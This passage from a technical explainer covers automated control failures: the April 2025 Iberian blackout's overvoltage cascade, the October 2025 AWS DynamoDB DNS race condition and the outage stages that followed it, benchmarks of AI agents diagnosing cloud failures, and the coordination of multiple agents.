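|---|---|
| Pick the device with the earliest critical alarm | 65.0% |
| Language model that could also query the network map | 62.5% |
| Language model | 60.0% |
| Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's own timing-based method | 57.5% |

The simple rule beat the researchers' own method in 13 of 15 runs and was right 77.3% of the time on real alarms from a network operator. The gap between the rule and the language model is small, and a different model might close it. Still, anyone selling a more complex tool should have to show that it beats this rule.

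The rule is unlikely to work as well on an oscillation. A broken network device usually fails before the devices that depend on it, so the first alarm is a good clue to the source. But in the example with twelve measurements, the first alarm would come from whichever measurement was closest to its limit when the swing began to grow, and that measurement could be far from the source.

Other researchers have language models respond to alarms as well as explain them. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, a new alarm prompts the model to look at the last four hours of measurements, make one diagnosis and choose one action. At least 15 minutes must pass between decisions, and the model can make no more than 12 in 48 hours. An operator at the target rate would receive 288 alarms in that time. These limits give each action time to show its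 effect before the next one, but the model can't respond to every alarm separately.

*OperAItor* also treats alarms as symptoms. One fault can trigger several of its 22 alarms, and acknowledging an alarm doesn't change the process or reset a safety trip. Agents have to find and correct the fault, or the process will deteriorate until it shuts down.

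## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. It was Europe's worst blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation. ENTSO-E is the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids. Its panel of 49 experts published the full report on 20 March 2026.

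Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the load in each country, according to Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that Portugal's grid was fully restored by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by about 04:00.

No AI agents were involved in the blackout. The automatic controllers followed fixed rules, and people in control rooms made the larger decisions. Unlike experimental AI agents, the controllers didn't learn from experience or negotiate over grid equipment. The blackout is therefore good evidence of how fixed rules and human corrections can combine on shared equipment, but it can't show whether AI agents would have done better or worse.

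### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a line. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and much higher voltages can damage equipment. The current in these lines alternates, completing 50 cycles a second. Coils and capacitors store energy in one part of each cycle and return it in the next. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow *reactive power* and measure it in megavars (Mvar). It does no net work, but equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

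Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power and absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. If operators connect a second, identical line to share the flow, each line carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much reactive power as the single line did. Together the two lines absorb half as much as before and supply twice as much, so the voltage rises.

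Several kinds of equipment keep voltage in range. Large conventional generators have automatic voltage regulators, closed loops that smoothly adjust how much reactive power the generator supplies or absorbs. *Shunt reactors*, which Spanish operators connected and disconnected by hand, are large coils that absorb reactive power. Some transformers change their ratio in steps, but only after the voltage has stayed outside a set range (the deadband) for a certain time.

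Solar and wind plants connect to the grid through electronic converters called inverters, which can also regulate voltage. Portugal required plants to regulate voltage this way, while Spain required them to hold a fixed *power factor*, keeping their reactive power in constant proportion to the real power they generated. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW it generates. The plant keeps this ratio whatever the grid's voltage is. If it cuts its output when voltage is already high, it absorbs less reactive power and pushes the voltage higher.

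### Why grids oscillate

Generators across continental Europe rotate in step, and the lines between them act somewhat like springs. After a disturbance, the generators in one region can speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and power surges back and forth between them. Engineers describe how fast such a swing dies out with the *damping ratio*, ζ. Each full swing is the previous one multiplied by

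exp(−2πζ / √(1 − ζ²))

Each swing is about 28% as large as the one before when damping is 20%, and about 73% as large when damping is 5%. At zero damping the swings stay the same size, and below zero they grow.

Growing power oscillations can bring down a grid. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackout in western North America on 10 August 1996, when an oscillation on the lines between Oregon and California grew from 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about seventy seconds. The loss of two other lines had reduced the damping from about 8% to 2%. Several grid operators in the region now respond to oscillations by connecting more lines. Reducing the power flow between the oscillating regions also helps.

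### Damping the oscillations raised the voltage

The first large oscillation in Spain began at 12:03 and lasted almost five minutes. It had a frequency of 0.63 Hz, or one cycle every 1.6 seconds, and mainly affected Spain and Portugal. Voltages swung by up to 30 kV, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica.

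The Spanish grid operator's control room followed a protocol agreed with the French operator. Staff connected extra 400 kV lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, and set a direct-current link with France to send a constant 1,000 MW. The oscillations had also lowered the average voltage, so staff disconnected shunt reactors to raise it. They disconnected more at 12:16, when the 0.6 Hz oscillation returned.

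At 12:19 a slower oscillation of about 0.2 Hz appeared, in which Spain and Portugal swung against eastern Europe. The operators connected more lines, cut exports to France by another 500 MW, and began to reduce exports to Portugal by 545 MW. By 12:22 this oscillation had died out too.

All of these measures raised the voltage. The extra lines spread the flow more thinly, which had the effect calculated above. Lower exports reduced the load on the lines further. Most of the export cut came from solar plants in the south, which absorbed less reactive power as they generated less. The disconnected reactors had been absorbing reactive power, and they no longer needed to be off once the oscillations stopped.

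The operators' corrections thus outlasted the problem they were meant to solve. Staff started reconnecting reactors at 12:22, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. They had also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia, which would have regulated voltage and helped damp oscillations, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

Studies disagree on how much the measures helped. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report estimates that damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the faster oscillation and 4% for the slower one. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation*, a 2026 study by the US research institute EPRI, calls the measures relatively ineffective, because damping was close to zero during the oscillations and new oscillations kept appearing. Both findings can be right, because EPRI measured damping while the grid was still oscillating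 and the other estimates include the recovery.

Red Eléctrica later concluded that a solar plant in Badajoz province, generating about 250 MW, had been driving the first oscillation, probably through a fault in the plant's controls. Better damping may have made the swings smaller, but an oscillation driven from outside stops when its source does, so operators could have dealt with the plant directly if they had known it was the source.

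The choice of lines also matters. In a model of the 1996 blackout, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed each of the three lines between Oregon and California in turn. Removing either of two lines reduced damping from 4.8% to about 2%, while removing the third reduced it to −4%. Spain's operators connected 11 lines. A few well-chosen ones might have provided much of the damping with less extra voltage, although a model of a different grid isn't enough to establish that.

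Doing nothing would also have been risky, as the events of 1996 show. The panel treats the measures as part of the conditions for the blackout, not as its direct cause. After the measures took effect, the voltage was still below 420 kV and within Spain's limits.

### Ninety seconds

At 12:32:00 large renewable plants began to reduce their output, by about 500 MW in total, to follow new schedules. Red Eléctrica notes that inverters can change output within seconds when market prices change, much faster than older plants can. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the reduction alone removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption.

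Smaller generators made things worse. About 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switched off. Then the larger disconnections began:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
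| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

*Overvoltage relays* disconnected these plants. The relays protect a plant's equipment by cutting the plant off when the voltage passes a set limit, but a plant that is absorbing reactive power also holds down the grid's voltage. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, more than the entire 500 MW reduction had removed, so the voltage rose on the rest of the grid when they disconnected.

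Suppose three hypothetical plants have relays that disconnect them at 436, 438 and 440 kV, and losing any one plant raises the voltage by 3 kV. At 435 kV all three stay connected. At 436 kV the first disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439 kV and disconnects the second. The voltage then rises to 442 kV, and the third disconnects too. Every relay has worked as designed, but the voltage ends at 445 kV, 10 kV higher than if it had started at 435 kV. Albustami and Taha describe the real cascade as positive feedback of this kind. Ordinary voltage control, which is negative feedback, was by then too weak or too slow to stop the rise.

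Spain's rules left little or no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. The 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in the harmonized European range, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Many relays were also set lower than the rules allowed, and some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. At least ten disconnections broke the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation. Correct settings would have helped, but each disconnection would still have raised the voltage.

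By 12:33:18 Spain had lost about 2.5 GW of generation, roughly a tenth of its load. Frequency fell, and automatic *load shedding* cut off customers to match demand to the remaining supply. Bialek points out that these customers had also been absorbing reactive power and keeping the lines loaded, so cutting them off raised the voltage again and more generators disconnected. The panel found that the load shedding worked as designed. Cutting off customers is the right response to a shortage of generation, but the designers had not prepared for a cascade driven by voltage.

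More reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. According to the panel's simulations, more *inertia* (the energy stored in heavy rotating generators, which slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

### What operators could see

Little on the operators' main displays would have warned them at 12:32, because the oscillations had ended and voltages were within limits. According to a chapter of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), none of the oscillations met the criteria of the official scale for grid incidents. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds.

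The operators' voltage readings also came from different places than the relays'. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the Granada relay responded to the voltage on the transformer's 220 kV side. The 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European limit. Someone watching only the 400 kV grid would have had no reason to expect a disconnection there.

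Small generators were harder still to monitor. Red Eléctrica receives no direct measurements from units below 1 MW, including rooftop solar. Around 12:22 its operators could have noticed an anomalous 845 MW rise in demand. Later analysis showed that nearly 700 MW of this apparent rise was lost output from small units that had disconnected or cut back. On a display of total demand, a neighbourhood whose solar panels have switched off looks the same as one that has started using more electricity. Operators need to respond differently to the two, because solar panels switching off is an early sign that voltage is too high somewhere.

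Other early signs came soon after 11:00, when the voltage rose by about 30 kV in some substations and transformers supplying the railway disconnected at two sites near Zaragoza. In its report, Red Eléctrica calls this a possible prelude to what followed. When the company's engineers reviewed the data afterwards, they also found small 0.6 Hz disturbances from 10:30 onwards.

EPRI raises a different concern, that operators may not have known the current state of the grid. They made more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every five or ten minutes, so the grid may have changed several times between checks. EPRI adds that public reports do not document which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed.

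Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow to stop the cascade in the final 38 seconds, when only fast automatic equipment could have limited the voltage rise. Operators in Spain could usefully intervene only in the ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and 12:32, whereas those at Milford Haven had about five hours. In those ten minutes, the Spanish operators needed to know how much more reactive power they could absorb and how close the relays were to acting, but they could not determine either from the voltage on the 400 kV lines.

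### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica mainly blames the generators. It argues that the grid complied with all operating procedures at noon, that damping the oscillations had to take priority, and that conventional plants then failed to regulate voltage as the rules required. It also argues that some plants disconnected too early. In a separate statement, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the fast control that generators were required to provide.

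The large power companies blame the grid operator. Their association, Aelec, says that Red Eléctrica ran the system that day with the year's lowest level of conventional synchronous generation and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). EPRI's review, which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, also found that the number of units scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. One unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

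The Spanish government's investigation, presented in June 2025, described a "multifactorial origin" and ruled out a cyberattack. It also found that the operator's measures against the oscillations had inadvertently raised the voltage, according to Energymagz's *Spain attributes April power outage to grid instability and control failures*. The government has denied that its reliance on renewables and plan to close nuclear plants exposed the grid to a blackout (Euronews, 2026). Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* quotes Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, as saying in a briefing that the problem was voltage control, "regardless of the type of generation".

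The panel did not assign liability, and its findings support parts of both main cases. Several large conventional generators reached their required reactive power less than 75% of the time, but the rules set no response time and no financial penalty for falling short. Only ten conventional plants were regulating voltage, few of them in the south, so each one that underperformed mattered more. I think the generators are right to complain about scheduling and the operator is right to complain about delivery, and neither side's failure excuses the other's.

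Some uncertainty will remain because records are missing. Some plant owners told investigators they do not record disconnections. The panel's leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect, but its members included experts from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC.

The CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, is deciding who broke the rules. It opened proceedings in April 2026 and expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that three cases involve alleged "very serious" infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia. In December 2026 the regulator was preparing its first proposed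 fines, all for minor infringements and capped at €600,000.

Spain's competition regulator has criticized how Red Eléctrica coordinated the restoration and warned that nobody had ever tested the whole process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). On the night of the blackout, several regions failed to restart their local grids from their own power stations and had to wait for power from their neighbours.

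### Recommendations on monitoring and damping

The panel's recommendations are voluntary. It wants grid operators to monitor their remaining reactive power in real time and to develop indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes. It also recommends more *phasor measurement units*, instruments that take precisely timed readings many times a second, to detect oscillations and locate their source. This is the same task as tracing the oscillation at the Eastman plant, except that operators would have minutes instead of days. Other proposals would let operators see small generators down to the level of individual local circuits and require a check after every unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day. Such checks should catch events like the disconnection of the railway transformers that morning.

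Albustami and Taha built a method for turning better measurements into a warning. For each possible event, it calculates which relays would act before voltage controls could respond. In simulations, including a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the relays' response time. The method needs each relay's settings and the voltage where it measures. When these are missing, it reports that it cannot confirm the plant is safe, as it probably would have for many plants in Spain.

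To damp oscillations, the panel proposes a common European framework in which operators share grid models and tune *power system stabilizers*, which adjust a generator's voltage regulator to oppose the swings. Some large Spanish generators had no stabilizers. EPRI argues that starting generators with well-tuned stabilizers usually damps oscillations between regions better than connecting lines does, and asks why operators did not call on hydroelectric plants. These generators would also have helped control voltage, so using them to damp the oscillations would not have made the voltage problem worse.

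The panel also wants automatic shunt reactors, and renewable plants that respond to voltage instead of holding a fixed power factor. These changes would remove a major cause of the blackout, but they would also mean many more controllers adjusting linked voltages. On 6 April 2026, a 500 kV line in the eastern United States was out of service for work on a switch when voltages near several solar plants began to oscillate. The oscillations spread over a wide area and died out once the line was back. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues' initial analysis suggests that the plants' controllers were stable with the line connected and unstable without it. A weaker grid responds more strongly to the same correction, so losing the line raised the loop's gain without any change to the controllers. Engineers who switch Spain's plants to voltage control will need to tune them for the grid at its weakest,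 with lines out of service.

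## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out servers and databases that many other companies use to run their services. Late on 19 October 2025, its automation emptied the internet address record for DynamoDB, a database service, in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage interrupted Amazon's own video and music streaming and disabled the messaging app Signal for hours.

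As in Spain, the automation followed fixed rules, but it was still an always-on optimizing agent, meant to distribute traffic well. Three copies of the same program did this work, and they conflicted even though they had the same goal.

The times below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which uses Pacific time, three hours behind Virginia:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
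| 11:48 PM | Automation empties DynamoDB's address record |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify the record as the source of the outage |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers restore the record, but new servers still fail to launch |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and start restarting the launch system |
| 5:28 AM | Launches begin to succeed, and a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 5:30 AM | Some load balancers begin to drop connections |
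| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load-balancer capacity |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Server launches recover fully |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic removal back on |

### One planner and three enactors

A program that connects to a service by name first looks up the service's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region that distribute requests among its servers, and DNS determines which load balancer a customer reaches. Amazon keeps adding capacity and replacing failed equipment, so the DNS records have to change constantly.

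A program called the planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists them and gives each a weight. A load balancer with twice the weight receives about twice the traffic. Another program, the enactor, writes the latest plan into Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Amazon runs three enactors, each in a different availability zone (a group of data centres), so that updates continue if one fails.

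Amazon engineer Craig Howard described the design in a conference talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Customers can reach DynamoDB through several *endpoints*, such as one for each version of the internet's address system. Each endpoint has a lock, and only the enactor holding that lock can update the endpoint. An enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. The locks are text records in Route 53. Other Amazon teams store such locks in DynamoDB, but this system has to work when DynamoDB is down.

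### How the record became empty

The outage began with a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs happen to act. These are the steps, with plan numbers made up for illustration:

| Step | What happens | Live plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the live plan | 109 |
| 2 | A keeps failing to get a lock, while the other enactors apply newer plans | 144 |
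| 3 | Enactor B applies plan 145 to every endpoint | 145 |
| 4 | B begins to delete plans that are much older than 145 | 145 |
| 5 | A gets the lock and applies plan 110 to the main endpoint | 110 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 110 | None |

Enactor A checked its plan only once, before it started on the list of endpoints, and the result was no longer correct by the time A wrote to the main endpoint. This is another form of loop delay, since A acted on information that was dozens of plans old.

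The lock kept two enactors from updating the same endpoint at once, but it did not help because it did not ensure that the enactor holding it had a current plan. To prevent this, an enactor would have to compare plans and write in a single step. The clean-up needed a similar check, because it selected plans by age and deleted one that was in use.

The designers had considered that an enactor might apply a slightly old plan, which would do little harm because the next update would replace it. They had not expected an enactor to apply a plan so old that it was already due for deletion. Failed attempts to get a lock are usually spread evenly across the three enactors, but this time the same enactor failed several times in a row and fell further behind with each wait.

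### Why the automation could not repair it

The planner was still producing good plans, and applying any of them would have fixed the empty record. But each update also changed a second record, which pointed to the previously live plan so that engineers could quickly return to it. The enactors changed both records in a single transaction, so either both changes took effect or neither did. Because plan 110 had been deleted, the second record had no previous plan to point to. That change failed, so the new plan didn't take effect either.

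All three enactors ran the same code and failed in the same way. Running three copies protects a service against a broken machine but not against a bug in the code they share.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms that were meant to make the service more reliable but contributed to the outage: the redundant enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transaction and the rollback record. Each is a sensible choice by itself.

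Repeated testing might never have revealed the fault, because it required unusual timing. After the outage, engineers built a *formal model*, a mathematical description that software can search for every sequence of steps that breaks a rule. Using it, they found that the original design was correct and that later code changes had introduced the race. A model built at the design stage would therefore have missed the race unless someone had kept comparing the model with the running code.

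### Finding the cause among hundreds of alarms

The team responsible for the enactors received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it. At Milford Haven, the most important alarm had also come in among hundreds of others. Howard said that teams often respond to an incident by adding another alarm, and advised them to think about how people will cope when all the alarms go off together.

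Some failures were also hard to detect because the failing systems still returned responses. DNS lookups for DynamoDB returned an answer with no addresses instead of an error, so a monitor that counted failed lookups would not have detected the problem. Amazon's customer-support site was designed to bypass an account-checking system if it stopped responding, but that system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate users.

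Repairs were slow partly because many of the engineers' tools relied on the enactor, the component that had failed. The plans also had long random identifiers, which tired people found hard to tell apart. Surfing Complexity praises Howard for discussing these difficulties but criticizes the talk's closing lessons for leaving out how to make the next incident easier to diagnose.

### The backlog that stopped server launches

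Amazon's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, many of which share one physical machine. A management program holds a *lease* on each physical machine and has to renew it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. During the DynamoDB outage, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not launch new ones on a machine without a lease.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the management program tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

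A hypothetical example shows how this can stop all progress. Suppose the program can process 1,000 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 20,000 machines need leases. In the first five minutes, 5,000 machines get them. The other 15,000 attempts then expire, and the program adds 15,000 new ones behind them. If it still has to work through the expired attempts, it spends the next 15 minutes running at full capacity without completing a lease, and by then the new attempts have expired too.

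Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected parts of the management program, which emptied their queues. In the example, with an empty queue and a limit of 5,000 attempts at a time, the remaining 15,000 machines would get their leases in 15 minutes. The real system took 74 minutes, finishing at 5:28 AM.

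Another program then had to send network settings to all the new servers, along with updates about servers that had shut down during the outage. This program also began to fall behind at 6:21 AM, and the delays lasted until 10:36 AM. New servers started but could not communicate properly until their settings arrived.

### Load balancers that removed healthy servers

The late network settings caused the third stage of the outage. Amazon's Network Load Balancer service regularly tests its own equipment and the servers behind it, and stops sending traffic to anything that fails. It was testing new servers before their network settings had fully arrived. Healthy servers could fail one test and pass the next, so the service repeatedly removed them from DNS and put them back.

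These changes created extra work for the testing system, which slowed down. The delays triggered a stronger automatic response that removed a load balancer's capacity in an entire availability zone. Customers lost connections when the remaining zones could not carry the traffic. As with the overvoltage relays in Spain, a protective action put more strain on the rest of the system.

The removals also affected Lambda, a service that runs short programs for customers. From 7:04 AM, failed health tests led automation to shut down some of the servers that Lambda depended on. The automation would normally have launched replacements, but server launches were still impaired, so Lambda ran short of capacity.

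Amazon's monitoring detected the failing tests at 6:52 AM, 82 minutes after the connection errors began. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones. This restored all the healthy capacity and ended the connection errors, which is strong evidence that the removals had caused them.

### How far it was a metastable failure

A *metastable failure* is a degraded state that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. A researcher at the University of New Hampshire compares it to a cereal box, which a small jolt can knock over but which takes much more effort to stand up again.

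Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its client gives up on a request after five seconds and retries it up to five times. The researchers raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned it to 5. The server never recovered when its queue had room for 150 requests, but it did when the queue had room for only 35.

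The waiting time explains the difference. A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, so the client has given up on every request before the server reaches it. Five new requests a second, each with five retries, can produce 30 requests a second, three times what the server can handle. A queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so answers arrive in time and the retries stop. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge but lets the server recover afterwards.

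*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a failure needs a feedback loop, at least in a simplified model of how work flows through a system. A loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue has one and recovers without help.

By this standard, the Amazon outage was only partly metastable:

| Stage | Did it sustain itself? |
|---|---|
| Empty DNS record | It persisted, but the system was stuck, with no growing load to keep it down |
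| Server leases | Yes. Timeouts created more work after DynamoDB had recovered |
| Network settings | Probably not. It was a long backlog that shrank as the program worked through it |
| Load balancers | Possibly. Failed tests created more load, but their original cause was still present |

Nobody can know whether the load-balancer removals would have continued after network settings returned to normal, because engineers had stopped them an hour earlier.

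The distinction affects which repairs are worth making. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021, quoted in Brooker 2021), the paper that introduced the framework, describes the sustaining loop, rather than the trigger, as the root cause. Many different triggers can start the same loop. Fixing the race between the enactors protects DynamoDB's DNS records, but if the database failed for another reason, EC2's leases could expire and pile up again.

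### Amazon's fixes and limits on removal

Amazon disabled the planner and enactors worldwide, finishing at 5:38 AM on 20 October, before its engineers knew exactly what the race condition was. The last plan stayed live in each of the other regions. This is the simplest kind of fallback, and it was feasible because DynamoDB could do without emergency capacity for a few days. Engineers had a fix by 22 October, installed it in one region on 24 October, and had the automation running everywhere again by 28 October.

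The summary announced four kinds of change:

- For DynamoDB, Amazon would fix the race and add protections against applying incorrect plans.
- For load balancers, it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health tests trigger a switch away from a zone.
- For server launches, it would add tests of the lease-recovery process, which previously had no established procedure.
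- For network settings, it would limit incoming work according to the length of the queue.

The limit on removal is useful beyond Amazon. Suppose an application runs in three equal zones and needs 60% of its total capacity. It can lose one zone and still have 67%, but if faulty tests remove a second zone, it has only 33% and overloads. Limiting removal to one zone at a time prevents this. But if two zones really do fail, the load balancer keeps sending some requests to failed servers. Whether the limit is worth it depends on how often the tests are wrong, and a test that suddenly fails nearly every server may be faulty.

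The order of removals and additions can matter as much as their size. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A manager program was supposed to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Sleep took effect at once, but waking took longer. After a few crashes, the remaining servers were so overloaded that they failed to send their signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. The newly woken servers were then overloaded in the same way. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

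The researchers solved this by delaying each sleep command until the servers being woken were active. The delay has to exceed the time a server takes to wake plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the manager must wait more than 70 seconds before putting a server to sleep. They proved that this restores the minimum number of servers, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough are active. In practice, overloaded servers may need time to clear their queues, so the delay would need to be longer.

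### AI agents diagnosing cloud failures

After the outage, Howard's team used Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to search large log files. The assistant found an anomaly at 11:49:33 PM, but the outage had started at 11:48, so the anomaly was an effect, not the cause. The finding still narrowed the search enough for engineers to work out the sequence of events.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 90 failures in working cloud systems. The agents had to explain each failure and then repair it. One of the metastable problems combined a timeout of 50 milliseconds, up to 30 retries and a load of 3,000 requests a second, so a brief strain on the processors set off a retry storm.

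Each metastable problem had two interacting causes, a bad application setting and a limit on processor power or memory. The agents reliably found the application setting, but none identified both causes in any run. The resource limit produced no error messages, so an agent could find it only by looking at the configuration. In one run, OpenAI's Codex found the limit but dismissed the application setting as a side effect.

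The agents sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the application, which cleared the accumulated retries. Across the whole benchmark, they repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that an agent understood the failure, and a wrong explanation in the incident log could mislead people trying to prevent the next failure.

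The table gives the share of runs in which an agent both diagnosed and repaired the failure, without any added distractions:

| Agent and model | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet-4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet-4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

The new kinds include hardware faults and combined failures as well as metastable ones. There were only 13 such problems, with three runs each, so the percentages are rough. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Claude Code improved to 48.7% on these problems, although every agent did worse overall. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

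A common mistake was to settle on the first plausible anomaly and interpret later evidence to fit it. In an outage like Amazon's, with hundreds of alarms from affected services, the first anomaly an agent finds will usually be an effect of the failure rather than its cause.

### Coordinating several agents

AI agents are also starting to change cloud systems alongside people and other agents. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which agent A has to delete a virtual server while agent B has to replace it by deleting and recreating it. If B deletes the server first, A's request fails, and A keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement B has created. If A deletes it first, B finds the server missing and recreates it, which undoes A's work. Whether the server exists at the end depends on which agent deletes it first,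 and neither agent learns what the other was trying to do.

The CloudWeaver system sits between the agents and the cloud provider and keeps a shared record of resources and how they depend on one another. When an agent requests a change, CloudWeaver works out what the change would affect. Just before forwarding the request, it checks the request again against the current record, locks the affected resources and reserves any capacity the change needs. If the request conflicts with another agent's change, the first agent gets a report that identifies the conflict and the other agent's purpose.

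The second check addresses the gap that let plan 110 go live. But Amazon could not simply have made its enactors rely on such a system, because it had designed them to depend on as little as possible during an outage. Any shared coordinator has to keep working when the services it coordinates have failed.

Li and colleagues tested CloudWeaver on six operations in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Running them one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Running them in parallel wherever their order allowed took 18.33 seconds, but Azure rejected one because it collided with another. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds. This short trial shows that CloudWeaver can prevent collisions without making every agent wait, but the trial didn't include agents with incompatible goals.

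### Races and opposed objectives

Amazon's three enactors had the same goal, and only the timing of their actions caused trouble. If A had applied plan 110 just before B applied plan 145, B would have replaced it and nobody would have noticed. A race like this can remain hidden for years and then cause damage in a single step. Making each controller respond more gently doesn't prevent it, because the strength of the corrections isn't the problem. Each enactor should instead check and write in one step, so that nothing can change between the check and the write.

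Agents with opposed objectives can undo each other's work even when their information is current. In another case from the 2026 paper by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat, so a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and assigned it more work, which kept it overheating. Fresher data would not have solved this, because the load balancer had no temperature data.

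Li and colleagues' two agents, one keeping the virtual server deleted and the other keeping it available, would also have this problem if they ran continuously. They could delete and recreate the server forever. Locks would only make them take turns, and every request could pass a check for stale data because each agent would have seen the other's latest change. To stop them, someone has to decide which goal takes priority, or an arbiter has to enforce a minimum dwell time between changes.

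Engineers can tell a race from a conflict of objectives if the log records which version of the data each change was based on. In a race, an agent overwrites a newer version that it never read. When objectives conflict, each agent reads the latest version and then reverses it, so the setting keeps returning to earlier values.

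## Two software agents on a mobile network testbed

Opposed objectives are hard to avoid in a mobile network, because operators are beginning to run control programs from different vendors on the same radio equipment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested two such programs in September 2026. One gave a group of users a larger share of radio capacity to cut their delays, and the other reduced the total capacity to save energy. When both ran, the shared settings kept changing. An arbiter called AURA, placed between the programs and the network, almost stopped these changes.

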